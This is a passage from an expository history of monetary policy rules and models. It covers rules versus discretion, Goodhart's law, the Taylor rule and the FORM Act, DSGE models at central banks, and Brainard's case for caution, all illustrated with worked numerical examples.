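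Let a = 1 and b = 3. Under discretion the central bank takes πe as given. An extra point of inflation brings a benefit of 3 and harm that grows with π. The two are equal at π = 3, so the bank chooses 3 per cent whatever people expect. People can do the same calculation, so they expect 3 per cent. Inflation then surprises nobody, so the benefit is zero and the loss is 0.5 × 3² = 4.5. A bank that can commit itself knows that people will expect whatever it promises, so inflation can bring no benefit. It therefore promises zero inflation, and its loss is zero.

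| Loss | People expect 0% | People expect 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank delivers 0% | 0 | 9 |
| Central bank delivers 3% | −4.5 | 4.5 |

A governor cannot solve the problem alone, because the outcome also depends on what people expect. If people expect 3 per cent inflation and the governor delivers zero, unemployment rises and the loss is 9, twice what it would be if the governor had delivered 3 per cent. A promise of zero inflation is also hard to believe, because if people did believe it, the governor could reduce the loss to −4.5 by breaking it.

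Barro and Gordon then asked whether concern for its reputation could make the bank keep its promises without a law. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 3 per cent inflation for one period and then trust the bank again. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the bank gains 4.5 now and loses 4.5 in the next period. It cares somewhat less about the next period, so it breaks the promise. But it will keep a promise of somewhat higher inflation. If the next period counts for 90 per cent as much as this one, the lowest inflation the bank will stick to is 3 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.16 per cent. If the next period counts for half as much, as it might with an election coming, the lowest rate is 1 per cent.

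Reputation also requires that the public can see what the bank is doing. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) compares a central bank that promises a fixed exchange rate, which anyone can check, with one that promises slow growth of the money supply, which the public in the model can't observe directly. When inflation is high under the second promise, people can't tell whether the bank broke its promise or had bad luck, so they sometimes punish a bank that kept its word.

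The theory explains actual inflation less well than its logic would suggest. Alan Blinder, vice-chair of the Fed in the mid-1990s, later wrote that he had never encountered the temptation it describes. If a central bank doesn't want unemployment below the natural rate and isn't trying to shrink the public debt, then b is zero and discretion also produces zero inflation. The inflation in the example therefore comes from the bank's goals as much as from how often it optimises. Inflation also fell steeply in the United States and Britain in the early 1980s, though neither country had a binding rule.

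Stokey thinks that incompetence and pressure from interest groups cause many of the biggest policy blunders. That is still a reason to want rules, because a rule that is hard to change limits what a bad policymaker can do and may make results only slightly worse under a good one.

Kydland and Prescott recommended using economic theory to compare rules and then adopting a simple one, so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from it. They suggested that Congress could legislate such rules, to take effect only after two years. Discussing taxes in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (1980), they added that the best policy may be too complicated to explain to the public, which would make it useless.

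### Friedman's computer

The idea of binding the central bank was already four decades old. Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1936 that the law should require the Fed to keep the price level constant. According to Dwyer, Simons was mainly concerned with power and wanted elected representatives to settle monetary policy, rather than officials with very broad goals. The Fed would still have needed judgement to follow his rule, because it would have had to forecast how much money people wanted to hold. Simons also believed that the rule could not work unless the government restricted banks' ability to create money by lending, according to *Control of Finance as a Prerequisite for Successful Monetary Policy*.

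Milton Friedman wanted a rule that needed hardly any judgement. In 1958 he proposed to a committee of Congress that the money supply grow at a constant rate, and he had in mind 3 to 5 per cent a year. In *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*, Dellas and Tavlas treat this proposal as the start of the public debate. Friedman thought economists knew too little about the size and timing of monetary policy's effects to do better by adjusting the rate. Kydland and Prescott's argument, by contrast, holds even if policymakers know the size and timing exactly.

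*Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) reproduces part of one of Friedman's last interviews, in which the Wall Street Journal asked whether he still wanted a computer to run monetary policy. He did, provided it had the right program. He accepted that a wise manager would sometimes do better than a fixed rate of money growth, but thought this would be rare. "Surely a computer would have produced far better results during the 1930s", he said. In an earlier interview, published by the Cato Institute, he described a machine that would print the same number of dollars every week. Such a machine would have no forecast, loss function or model of the economy.

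Friedman had personal reasons for distrusting more ambitious models. In Taylor (2001), *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, he recalls working on alloys for jet engines during the Second World War. He fitted an equation to laboratory data on how long turbine blades lasted at high temperature, then used it to find the mixture that should last longest, keeping every ingredient within the range the laboratories had already tried. The equation predicted that the alloy would last about 200 hours, but when researchers at MIT made it, it broke after an hour or two. Friedman told Taylor that he didn't believe anybody could really understand a model with 40 equations.

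### Money targets and Goodhart's law

A constant growth rate for money stabilises spending only if velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands, is predictable. In America, the velocity of M1, a narrow measure of money that is mostly cash and checking accounts, had risen by about 3 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, a rule that M1 grow by 4 per cent a year would make total spending grow by about 7 per cent. If velocity fell by 3 per cent instead, the same rule would make spending grow by only 1 per cent and bring on a recession.

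In 1971 the British authorities removed limits on bank lending and let banks compete harder for deposits. The broad money supply then grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years, far more than equations fitted to the 1960s implied. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded from this in a paper for a 1975 conference at Australia's central bank that a regularity found in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, which the note on him in Friedman and Goodhart (2003), *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank*, lists among his "less serious pieces". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* marks the 1975 paper as the first reference to the law.

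The clearest case came a few years later. To hold down the money supply, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme bankers called the corset. Banks responded by arranging credit between their customers in forms that did not count as deposits. The official measure of money grew more slowly, but borrowing continued. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books, and the main measure of money rose by about 5 per cent in a single month. Margaret Thatcher's government had just announced a target of 7 to 11 per cent growth for the year, but actual growth was close to 20 per cent.

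By that figure, British policy was very loose in 1980, even though interest rates were high, the pound was strong and the country was in a deep recession. Inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983, although the government kept missing its targets. By 1987 it had stopped setting targets for broad money.

The US Congress had asked the Fed since 1975 to announce money targets. The Fed took them more seriously from October 1979, when its new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that it would control bank reserves and let interest rates move freely. The policy rate rose above 19 per cent in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. By 1983 inflation had fallen to about 3 per cent.

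Friedman did not consider this a test of his rule. He told Taylor that money growth fluctuated wildly in those years and that the targets gave Volcker "a shield behind which he could let interest rates go". On that account, the targets were useful mainly because they let the committee avoid defending interest rates it could hardly have voted for openly.

M1 velocity stopped rising in the early 1980s and then fell, and the Fed relaxed its pursuit of the M1 target in the autumn of 1982. Goodhart's law is only part of the explanation. Congress had allowed banks to pay interest on checking accounts, so people kept savings in them, and they would probably have done so even without an M1 target. Friedman said that he had preferred a broader measure, M2, for this reason. But he also dated the breakdown of the relation between money and output to the early 1990s, and it affected M2 as well. A computer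 programmed in 1980 to expand either measure at a constant rate would eventually have needed a new program.

### The Taylor rule

Research on rules therefore moved from money to interest rates. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, summed it up with a representative formula, the one that the central bank in the toy economy follows, but with r* put at 2 per cent instead of 1:

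policy rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The rule uses inflation over the past four quarters as a proxy for expected inflation. If inflation is at its 2 per cent target and the output gap is zero, the interest rate is 4 per cent.

Inflation enters the rule twice, so a rise of one point in inflation raises the policy rate by one and a half. If inflation goes from 2 to 4 per cent with no output gap, the policy rate goes from 4 to 7, and the real rate rises from 2 to 3. A rule that added only 0.8 points for each point of inflation would raise the policy rate to just 5.6 per cent. The real rate would then fall to 1.6, adding to inflation.

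Taylor set both coefficients at 0.5 without estimating them, choosing round numbers that were in the spirit of recent research and easy to discuss. Even so, the formula closely matched what the Fed did between 1987 and 1992, apart from its rate cuts after the stock market crash of October 1987. The match partly reflects hindsight, because Taylor measured the output gap from a trend line drawn through data up to 1992. Athanasios Orphanides later found that the rule fits those years much less closely when it uses the figures policymakers had at the time.

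Nobody on the committee had been following the formula, and Taylor did not want anyone to follow it mechanically. He wrote that operating a rule requires judgement and "cannot be done by computer". His example was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in October. The White House's economic advisers estimated that a temporary 50 per cent rise in oil prices would raise the overall price level by about 1 per cent and, after a longer delay, lower output by about the same amount. Applied literally, the rule would have raised the policy rate by about 1.5 points, then cut it by half a point once output fell.

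Taylor thought raising the rate would have been a mistake, because the evidence suggested the shock would soon pass. The current price of oil rose by $25, but the price for delivery at the end of 1991 rose by only about $4. Averaging inflation over a longer period would have handled the case better, but he preferred to keep the rule simple and let policymakers depart from it.

He proposed that the Fed's staff show the committee at every meeting how its decisions compared with such a rule, perhaps with several versions of it. This would help new members continue a policy that had worked. But it would not create commitment in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because the committee could ignore the comparison. To see how well a single formula performs when economists disagree about the economy, researchers test the same rule in several models.

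### Choosing the banker, the contract and the target

Other economists left the decision to people and tried to change what those people wanted. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the Barro–Gordon example, a banker with a = 3 chooses inflation of 1 per cent. The loss, measured by the public's formula, then falls from 4.5 to 0.5.

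An even stricter banker would do better still in the example, but only because it contains no shocks. Suppose that an oil shock will raise inflation by 4 points, that each point of lost output lowers inflation by one point, and that the public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of lost output. The best response is to accept 2 points of each, for a loss of 8. A banker who gives inflation three times the weight the public does chooses 1 point of inflation and 3 of lost output, for a public loss of 10. One who cares only about inflation gives up 4 points of output, for a public loss of 16. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who is stricter than the public but does not ignore output.

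In 1995 Carl Walsh showed how a contract could avoid this drawback. If the government charges the governor 3 for every point of inflation, the governor's loss becomes 0.5π² − 3(π − πe) + 3π. The two terms in 3π cancel, so the best choice is zero inflation. Because the charge per point is the same at any level of inflation, the governor has the same reasons as before to cushion a shock. Bennett McCallum objected that the contract only moves the problem to the government, which has no reason to collect the charge if it would like some surprise inflation.

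New Zealand came closest to trying it. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor signed a published agreement on inflation, with a first target of 0 to 2 per cent, and the minister could dismiss a governor who failed to meet it. Officials considered tying the governor's pay to the result but dropped the idea. Canada adopted an inflation target in 1991, and Britain did so in 1992, after currency markets forced the pound out of Europe's system of fixed exchange rates.

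In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of the policy rate. The government still set the inflation target, and the governor had to write a public letter of explanation whenever inflation missed it by more than one percentage point. The Bank now had what Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer had a few years earlier called instrument independence, but not goal independence.

According to the foreword to Friedman and Goodhart's volume, this division leaves no democratic deficit, since elected politicians still decide the objective. In his lecture in the volume, Goodhart opposed giving control of taxes and spending to a similar body, which would have to balance several objectives at once. The division is less clear in the United States, where Congress gave the Fed the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2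 per cent inflation.

An inflation target limits policymakers much less than a formula does, because they can still use any information and any model to reach it. Ben Bernanke calls this constrained discretion, and Dellas and Tavlas describe his long disagreement with Taylor about whether it constrains policymakers enough. Inflation was low and fairly steady in most countries that adopted targets in the 1990s. But when Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven of them with thirteen rich countries that had not, they found similar improvements in both groups after adjusting for initial inflation.

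### A rule in an act of Congress

Taylor's formula came closest to being written into law in 2015. On 19 November the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, or FORM Act, by 241 votes to 185. Within 48 hours of each policy meeting, the Fed would have had to send Congress its own policy rule, stating which quantities the rule responded to and by how much. It would also have had to explain and justify any difference between that rule and the bill's "reference policy rule", which was Taylor's 1993 formula with its original coefficients. Congress's audit office would have checked compliance, and failure to comply would have led to an audit of monetary policy and a summons for the chair to testify.

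Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed, wrote to House leaders to oppose the bill. She argued that no simple rule could take account of everything that matters, and that following one after the financial crisis would have meant higher unemployment and a weaker recovery. She also expected the audits to bring political pressure into individual rate decisions. The White House threatened to veto the bill.

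Supporters replied that the Fed would write its own rule, could amend it, and could depart from it when conditions changed, as long as it explained why. Taylor testified in favour of this approach. Prescott and Robert Lucas signed a statement of support.

The bill's supporters were right that its text did not bind the Fed to a formula. But every freedom they pointed to made the bill a weaker remedy for the problem Prescott had identified in 1977, because a committee that can rewrite its rule at each meeting has promised very little. The bill mostly required the Fed to explain its policy relative to a benchmark that Congress had chosen.

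That benchmark also depended on the measure of inflation used. In the autumn of 2015 American consumer prices were about 0.2 per cent higher than a year earlier on the Fed's preferred index, or 1.3 per cent higher without food and energy. With an output gap of −2.5 per cent, Taylor's formula gives a policy rate of 0.05 per cent on the first figure and 1.7 per cent on the second. The actual rate was just above zero, which was almost exactly the rule's rate on the first figure but more than a point and a half below it on the second.

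The Senate never passed the bill. The House approved a similar requirement in 2017 as part of a larger banking bill, which also failed. That year the Fed began to include comparisons with several policy rules, such as Taylor's, in its regular reports to Congress. In March 2025, Representative Thomas Massie went further and introduced a bill to abolish the Fed. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

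## DSGE models enter the central banks, 1999–2007

Taylor's rule describes how a central bank sets its interest rate, but not how the economy responds. During the 1990s academic economists settled on two equations to go with it, one for spending and one for prices, both derived from the choices of households and firms. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler surveyed the resulting three-equation New Keynesian model in their 1999 paper *The Science of Monetary Policy*. Over the next eight years central banks built much larger models around the same three equations.

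Economists call these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, or DSGE models. They are dynamic because the people in them plan ahead, and stochastic because random shocks keep hitting the economy. They are general equilibrium models because they cover the whole economy and everyone's plans have to be compatible.

### Three equations

The spending equation starts with a household that can consume now or later. Suppose it needs a real return of 1 per cent before it will postpone anything. If the real interest rate is 1 per cent, it plans the same consumption in both periods. If the rate is 2 per cent, saving pays, and in the simplest version the household plans to consume 1 per cent less now than in the next period. Writing E for what people expect, this gives

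x(t) = Ex(t+1) − (i(t) − Eπ(t+1) − r*)

The price equation comes from firms that cannot change their prices whenever they like. In a device of the economist Guillermo Calvo, each firm has a fixed chance, say one half, of being free to choose a new price in any period. It may be stuck with that price for a while, so it considers the costs it expects as well as today's. If costs move one for one with the output gap, the result is

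π(t) = Eπ(t+1) + 0.5x(t) + u(t)

where u is a shock to costs, such as dearer oil. The 0.5 follows from the chance of one half. If only a third of firms could choose a new price in each period, it would be about 0.17. The third equation is Taylor's rule, as before:

i(t) = r* + π(t) + 0.5(π(t) − 2) + 0.5x(t)

In a DSGE model, spending and inflation depend on what people expect to happen, so the economist can't work out each period from the one before, as in the toy economy. The economist instead has to look for a path that would come true if people expected it.

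Suppose r* is 1 per cent and a cost shock of one point arrives, then halves each period. In the solution, inflation is 3 per cent and the output gap is −1, and both the gap and inflation's excess over target halve each period. People therefore expect inflation of 2.5 per cent and a gap of −0.5 in the next period. The rule sets the interest rate at 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 per cent, so the real rate is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 per cent, half a point above r*. This gives a gap of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and inflation of 2.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 3 per cent, which match the solution.

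In the next case, the central bank reacts five times as strongly to inflation above target, so the first 0.5 in the rule becomes 2.5, and everybody knows about the change.

| | Rule with 0.5 | Rule with 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected inflation | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Real interest rate | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Output gap | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Inflation | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The policy rate is the same under both rules, now and in every later period. Under the tougher rule people expect less inflation, so 4 per cent is a higher real rate. That reduces spending, which lowers inflation and makes their expectation correct. A 1970s model that took a path for the policy rate as its input and held people's habits fixed would have produced the same forecast for both rules.

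DSGE models were the answer to the Lucas critique. Households' preferences and firms' constraints stay the same when policy changes, and the model works out the new behaviour from them. But this depends on people knowing the central bank's rule and believing the bank will follow it.

### What Smets and Wouters added

Central banks went on using older models until the late 1990s. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, thought the main reason was that early DSGE models fit the data poorly. In *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010), he explains that these models had seven or eight variables but only one or two kinds of shock, so the variables moved together far more closely than they do in reality.

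In *An Estimated Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Model of the Euro Area* (2003), Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Rafael Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium fitted a model with ten shocks to seven data series. Their American version, in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), has 14 equations and seven shocks. It uses data from 1966 to 2004 on output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, prices and the policy rate.

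Much of the extra size comes from frictions, obstacles that slow people's reactions. In the basic spending equation, households adjust at once to a change in interest rates, but real spending responds gradually. Smets and Wouters therefore gave households habits, so that they dislike falling below their recent standard of living. At the estimated strength of habit, today's consumption depends on past consumption with a weight of about 0.41 and on expected future consumption with a weight of 0.59. Firms pay a cost for changing investment quickly, and wages are sticky as well as prices. When Smets and Wouters weakened the frictions one at a time, they found that sticky prices and sticky wages were equally important to the fit, and that linking prices and wages to past inflation mattered little.

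The seven shocks affect productivity, the efficiency of investment, government and foreign spending, firms' profit margins, workers' wage demands, the policy rate, and the extra return that households require on their assets. The model has as many shocks as data series because with fewer, it would imply exact relationships between some of the series that real data would not satisfy. With seven, economists can account for every movement in the data as some mixture of shocks, so a good fit is less impressive than it sounds. Kocherlakota also calls the usual shocks "patently unrealistic" and asks why a whole population should suddenly want to work less in a particular quarter.

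### What the priors settle

Smets and Wouters estimated the model by Bayesian methods. They first wrote down a prior for each parameter, a best guess with a range around it. A computer then tried many combinations of values, calculated how probable the actual data would have been under each, and combined that probability with the prior to produce the posterior.

Suppose the prior for some parameter is 0.5, give or take 0.1, and the estimate from the data alone is 0.8, also give or take 0.1. The posterior is halfway between them, at 0.65. If the data are less precise, give or take 0.2, the posterior is only 0.56. When the data contain little information, the posterior stays close to the prior.

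| Parameter in the US model | Prior mean | Posterior mean | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms unable to choose a new price in a quarter | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.56–0.74 |
| The same share for wages | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Strength of habit | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Long-run response of the policy rate to inflation | 1.50 | 2.04 | 1.74–2.33 |
| Labour supply elasticity | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0.91–2.78 |

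The data moved the estimate for prices far from its prior. They hardly changed the estimate for labour supply, and its range remained almost as wide as before. When Smets and Wouters checked their priors by widening them by half, the estimates stayed very similar overall.

That check did not cover five parameters that they had fixed in advance because they could not estimate them from these data. One of these, set at 10, governs how quickly a firm loses customers as its price rises above its competitors' prices. A high value makes firms reluctant to raise prices far even when they can. This reluctance or infrequent price changes may explain sluggish inflation, but the seven series cannot distinguish between them.

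With the value at 10, the average price lasts about three quarters. If the value were zero and inflation equally sluggish, the paper's formula implies that the average price would last almost seven quarters. Smets and Wouters had a reason to choose 10, since studies of individual prices find fairly frequent changes. But the model's estimate of how often American firms reset their prices depended on that choice.

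In a forecasting test covering 1990 to 2004, before the financial crisis, the model roughly matched a good statistical model one quarter ahead and did considerably better up to three years ahead. Kocherlakota credits the 2003 paper and similar work with the spread of these models through central banks, although he thinks economists care too much about how closely a model fits past data. He argues that a model that matches every past fluctuation will probably do worse at predicting the effects of a new policy.

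### The central banks that adopted them

By March 2005 the central banks of Canada, England, Sweden, the euro area and the United States had DSGE projects, as did the International Monetary Fund, according to a footnote in *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?* by the Fed economist Jon Faust (2005). The Bank of Canada's project led to ToTEM, which replaced its older projection model around the end of 2005. Sweden's Riksbank built RAMSES, which extends the Smets–Wouters approach to a small economy that trades heavily, and later used it to compute optimal interest-rate paths. The Fed had SIGMA, a model of several countries, and EDO, a model of the United States.

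These central banks wanted a coherent account of the economy as well as an answer to the Lucas critique. Sbordone, Tambalotti and colleagues point out in *Policy Analysis Using DSGE Models* that a detailed account of the shocks makes it easier to trace their effects through the economy. When inflation came in too high, forecasters with an older model could use an add-factor without identifying the cause. Forecasters with a DSGE model had to name a shock, and their choice affected the rest of the forecast. If they chose strong demand, output should be high as well, and a higher policy rate would help with both. Wider profit margins should instead come with low output, leaving the committee with a trade-off between reducing inflation and supporting output.

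The Fed nevertheless continued to rely mainly on FRB/US, a semi-structural model, which mixes economic theory with equations fitted to past data. Herbst still described it as the Board's main model in 2018.

| | Smets–Wouters, US version | FRB/US |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 equations | About 380 equations, of which about 35 form the estimated core |
| Households | One, which plans for an endless future | Some spend all their income each quarter; many others in effect plan about five years ahead |
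| Expectations | Rational | Rational or based on past patterns, with a choice for each group |
| Shape | Straight-line approximation around a steady path | Curved relationships, including the floor under interest rates |

In policy simulations, the Fed's staff usually assumed that investors, employers and workers understood the whole model when pricing assets and setting prices and wages, while households based their expectations on past patterns. In FRB/US, the sensitivity of total spending to interest rates could also change with economic conditions, whereas in a linear model it is fixed. According to Brayton and colleagues, total spending in FRB/US became much less sensitive to interest rates when home building collapsed, because housing is the most sensitive sector.

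FRB/US is also easier to repair, because its designers can change one equation and leave most of the others alone. In a DSGE model the same preference may appear in several equations, so changing it to improve the consumption forecast can alter the investment forecast. Whether this constraint helps or gets in the way depends on whether the theory is right. The European Central Bank wanted both kinds of model. According to *Introducing ECB BASE* (2019), it later designed a semi-structural model as a workhorse for forecasts and policy simulations.

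### BEQM, a model in two layers

Bank of England staff were working on the Bank of England Quarterly Model (BEQM) by September 2000, and it entered the forecasting process in 2003. *To change or not to change* (Goutsmedt, Sergi and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the model's history from the Bank's archives and 30 interviews. It was mainly young staff economists who pushed for the model, because they wanted something closer to academic practice. Members of the rate-setting committee rarely mentioned models. One modeller recalled trying to keep the forecast process unchanged from the committee's point of view, saying "they should not notice the difference".

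Charles Bean, the chief economist, doubted that a DSGE model would be much use in committee meetings. He supported the project on condition that the model fitted the data about as well as the old one. The staff met this condition by building the new model in two layers.

The core contained the theory, in which households smoothed their consumption over a lifetime, firms maximised profits and bargained with workers over wages, and every flow of money had a source and a destination. The staff chose the core's parameters by hand, a slow process called calibration. A second layer, the non-core, used separate short-run equations to add influences such as consumer confidence.

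A hypothetical example shows how such layers combine. Suppose the theoretical core implies that household spending should eventually be 1 per cent lower, and a non-core equation closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap each quarter, a rate estimated from past data. The spending forecast is then 0.30 per cent lower in the first quarter, 0.51 per cent lower in the second and 0.66 per cent lower in the third.

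Judgement came on top of both layers. When the Bank of England introduced BEQM in 2004, it described the model's purpose as organising the committee's judgements and assumptions.

A committee member who wanted to trace a forecast could start with the Bank of England's (2005) book on BEQM, which gave the model's equations, data sources and parameter values. The member could also look at standard simulations, including one in which the policy rate rose unexpectedly by one percentage point for a year. Output responded most after about one year and inflation after about two, much as in the previous model. If people thought the rise meant that the Bank had lowered its inflation target, inflation responded much more strongly. A member could therefore see which assumption mattered and ask the staff to change it.

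Anyone could read BEQM's assumptions, but its forecasts were harder to trace. A modeller told Goutsmedt and colleagues that when the staff tried to break forecasts down, "it was difficult to say what was driving them", the core or the non-core part of the model.

Christopher Sims (2007) raised a related objection, noting that nobody could observe BEQM's core directly and that the Bank had not specified the probabilities of the core's possible movements. Without those probabilities, economists cannot say how likely a forecast error of a given size should be, so they have no objective way to tell whether an error of one point is bad luck or a sign that the theory is wrong. In *Improving Monetary Policy Models*, he had warned that modellers in this position tend to add a fix after each mistake until the model fits the past too closely.

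The Bank's outside reviewer, the econometrician Adrian Pagan, was much more favourable. In 2005 he judged BEQM a success, and argued that critics should recognise that its builders needed a model that was workable and familiar to policymakers. Opinion inside the Bank was divided, and one economist there thought the model satisfied neither the DSGE purists nor those who preferred the older methods.

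In 2011 the Bank replaced it with a more conventional DSGE model called COMPASS. Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues (2013), in *The Bank of England's forecasting platform*, describe a system in which a suite of other models filled the gaps in COMPASS. Goutsmedt and colleagues found no sign that poor forecasts prompted the Bank to change its model between 1974 and 2014.

### Faust's objection

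Faust argued that every model available to central banks was "grossly deficient" and would remain so for the foreseeable future. He compared monetary policy to chess. Mathematicians can solve endgames with a few pieces, but solving slightly bigger endgames will never solve the full game, which has too many positions. Good chess programs look a few moves ahead and score the resulting position with a rough formula that nobody has proved correct. Economists who refine small models they can solve exactly may likewise never reach one realistic enough to set policy by, and they still need judgement to get from the model to the decision.

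He also doubted that the new models had identified causes. Their builders needed prices and spending to react slowly, so they tried habits, adjustment costs and other frictions until the results looked right. Different frictions can fit the same data but imply different effects of policy. Having watched such models develop for years, Faust believed that designers did not consider a model finished until it produced the accepted answers to key questions. He called the models' assumptions "inscrutable" because an outsider could not tell why the designers preferred one set of causes to another.

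An experiment with SIGMA showed how much one flawed assumption could matter. Like most such models, SIGMA assumed that investors expect the same return in every currency. If American interest rates are a point above foreign ones, investors must expect the dollar to lose about 1 per cent a year. Actual exchange rates do not behave this way. SIGMA's builders first raised the American policy rate by one point in the standard model. The dollar rose at once and the trade balance worsened, though most of that effect had gone after six quarters.

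They then added a small, lasting departure from equal returns, of about 0.16 percentage points, roughly in line with estimates from real data. This time the dollar fell at once, and the trade balance improved immediately and kept improving for many quarters. American output hardly differed between the two runs, so a policymaker interested only in output could have ignored the flaw, but the first run had given the wrong sign for the dollar.

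Faust therefore wanted economists to list the model's serious faults alongside any policy advice and explain how each fault affected the advice. He did not want central banks to abandon DSGE models, because he thought they were very good for working out the logic of an unfamiliar shock. But he thought a single model would probably not give the best forecast, since averages of many different forecasts often do better.

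John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, defended the models in VoxEU's *DSGE models* as one input among many, useful for finding out which conclusions hold in several models and which depend on one. The Bank of England's *DSGE modelling for central bank policymaking* described them in much the same way in 2025.

This defence works if the other inputs are different and the central bank actually uses them. At the Fed, FRB/US and the DSGE models rested on different assumptions about households, so comparing their results could be informative. The Bank of England told the public in the 1990s that its forecasts came from a suite of models, but a former executive told Goutsmedt and colleagues that this was "a complete scam". Having several models also offers little protection against an omission they all share. According to Sims's *Central Bank Macro Modeling* (2018), most central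 bank models by then were variants of the New Keynesian DSGE model, with FRB/US a major exception.

### What the standard versions left out

The standard versions had a single household that represented everyone. It could borrow against all its future income at the going interest rate, and it never defaulted. The models also had no banks that took deposits, made loans and could run out of money. These omissions were connected, since a household that represents the whole population has nobody else to borrow from.

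Modelling everyone as a single household also hides much of the harm that recessions do. If output falls by 4 per cent for a year, every person in such a model loses about two weeks' pay. In reality most people keep their jobs, while some lose half their income or more. The Smets–Wouters model includes hours worked but has no unemployed people. Williams complained that the Fed's DSGE models therefore left out slack in the labour market, even though half of the Fed's mandate concerns employment. These models also treated every shock as temporary, so a lasting fall in r* could appear only as a long series of temporary adverse shocks.

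Trouble in credit markets could enter the Smets–Wouters model as a shock to the return that households require. A rise in that return discourages both consumption and investment, much as a credit squeeze would. But nothing in the model explains why the return rises, and the shock fades quickly. On average, only 22 per cent of it remains after one quarter and 5 per cent after two.

Some models did better on particular points. FRB/US and SIGMA both had consumers who simply spent their current income. In a 1999 model by Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, firms with weaker finances paid more to borrow. But economists mostly added such features one at a time, because models with several were hard to compute. Kocherlakota adds that the details of finance had seemed largely irrelevant to American business cycles since the Second World War, and that the United States had only two small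 recessions between 1982 and 2007.

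## Guarding against a wrong model, 1967–2008

Faust wanted economists to tell policymakers what was wrong with a model, but a committee that knows its model is faulty still has to set an interest rate. Under certainty equivalence, the committee can ignore uncertainty about future shocks, but not model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which description of the economy is right. From the late 1960s, economists developed several methods for handling model uncertainty, which often led to conflicting advice.

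### Brainard's case for caution

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), William Brainard considered a policymaker who has the right equation but does not know how strongly policy works. He found that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

Write p for the policy setting and k for its effect per unit, so that the outcome is kp. The policymaker knows only that k has mean k̄ and variance σ². If the target is y*, the expected squared miss is

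(k̄p − y*)² + σ²p²

The first term is the miss on average. The second is the spread of outcomes, which the policymaker creates by acting and which grows with p. The sum is smallest at

p = k̄y*/(k̄² + σ²)

Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by 1 per cent, and a unit of stimulus raises it by either 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, with equal odds. The average effect, k̄, is then 1 and its standard deviation, σ, is 0.5, so the best setting is 1/1.25 = 0.8 units of stimulus.

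| Stimulus | Output if policy is weak | Output if policy is strong | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

If the shortfall left by a stimulus of 0.8 carries over, the bank adds 0.16 on average in the next period and 0.03 in the period after that, so its policy looks gradual. Alan Blinder later called this "Brainard conservatism".

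The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) reports an attempt to measure the effect. Two Bank economists, Ben Martin and Chris Salmon, estimated a VAR on British data for 1980–97 and calculated the best interest-rate rule twice, once treating the coefficients as exact and once allowing for their margins of error. The rule that ignored those margins initially reacted about 1.5 times as strongly to an output shock. After two or three quarters the cumulative responses were similar, so caution mostly delayed the policy. Martin and Salmon allowed for imprecise coefficients but not for wrong equations, though wrong equations are probably the bigger worry with a VAR of four variables.

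### When caution is the mistake

Brainard knew of exceptions. In the example, suppose that policy is strong when output would otherwise be half a point lower than expected, and weak when it would be half a point higher. A full unit of stimulus then gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in the first case and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the second, so it always hits the target.

A more important exception arises when the bank does not know how long inflation will last. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target, and each point of output the bank gives up immediately lowers inflation by one point. Some fraction of any remaining excess carries over to the second and final period. The bank's loss is the sum of squared excess inflation in each period plus the square of lost output.

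If the bank leaves excess inflation of m and a fraction a of it persists, the expected loss is m² + (4 − m)² + E(a²)m². When a is certain to be one half, E(a²) is 0.25, and the bank should give up 2.22 points of output. When the excess is equally likely to vanish or to persist in full, the average fraction is still one half, but E(a²) is 0.5. Leaving inflation then carries a larger expected loss, so the bank should leave less of it and give up 2.40 points of output.

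*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* traces this result to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine, who had worked on the MINNIE exercise. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) confirmed that doubt about persistence can call for a stronger response, while doubt about other parameters calls for a weaker one.

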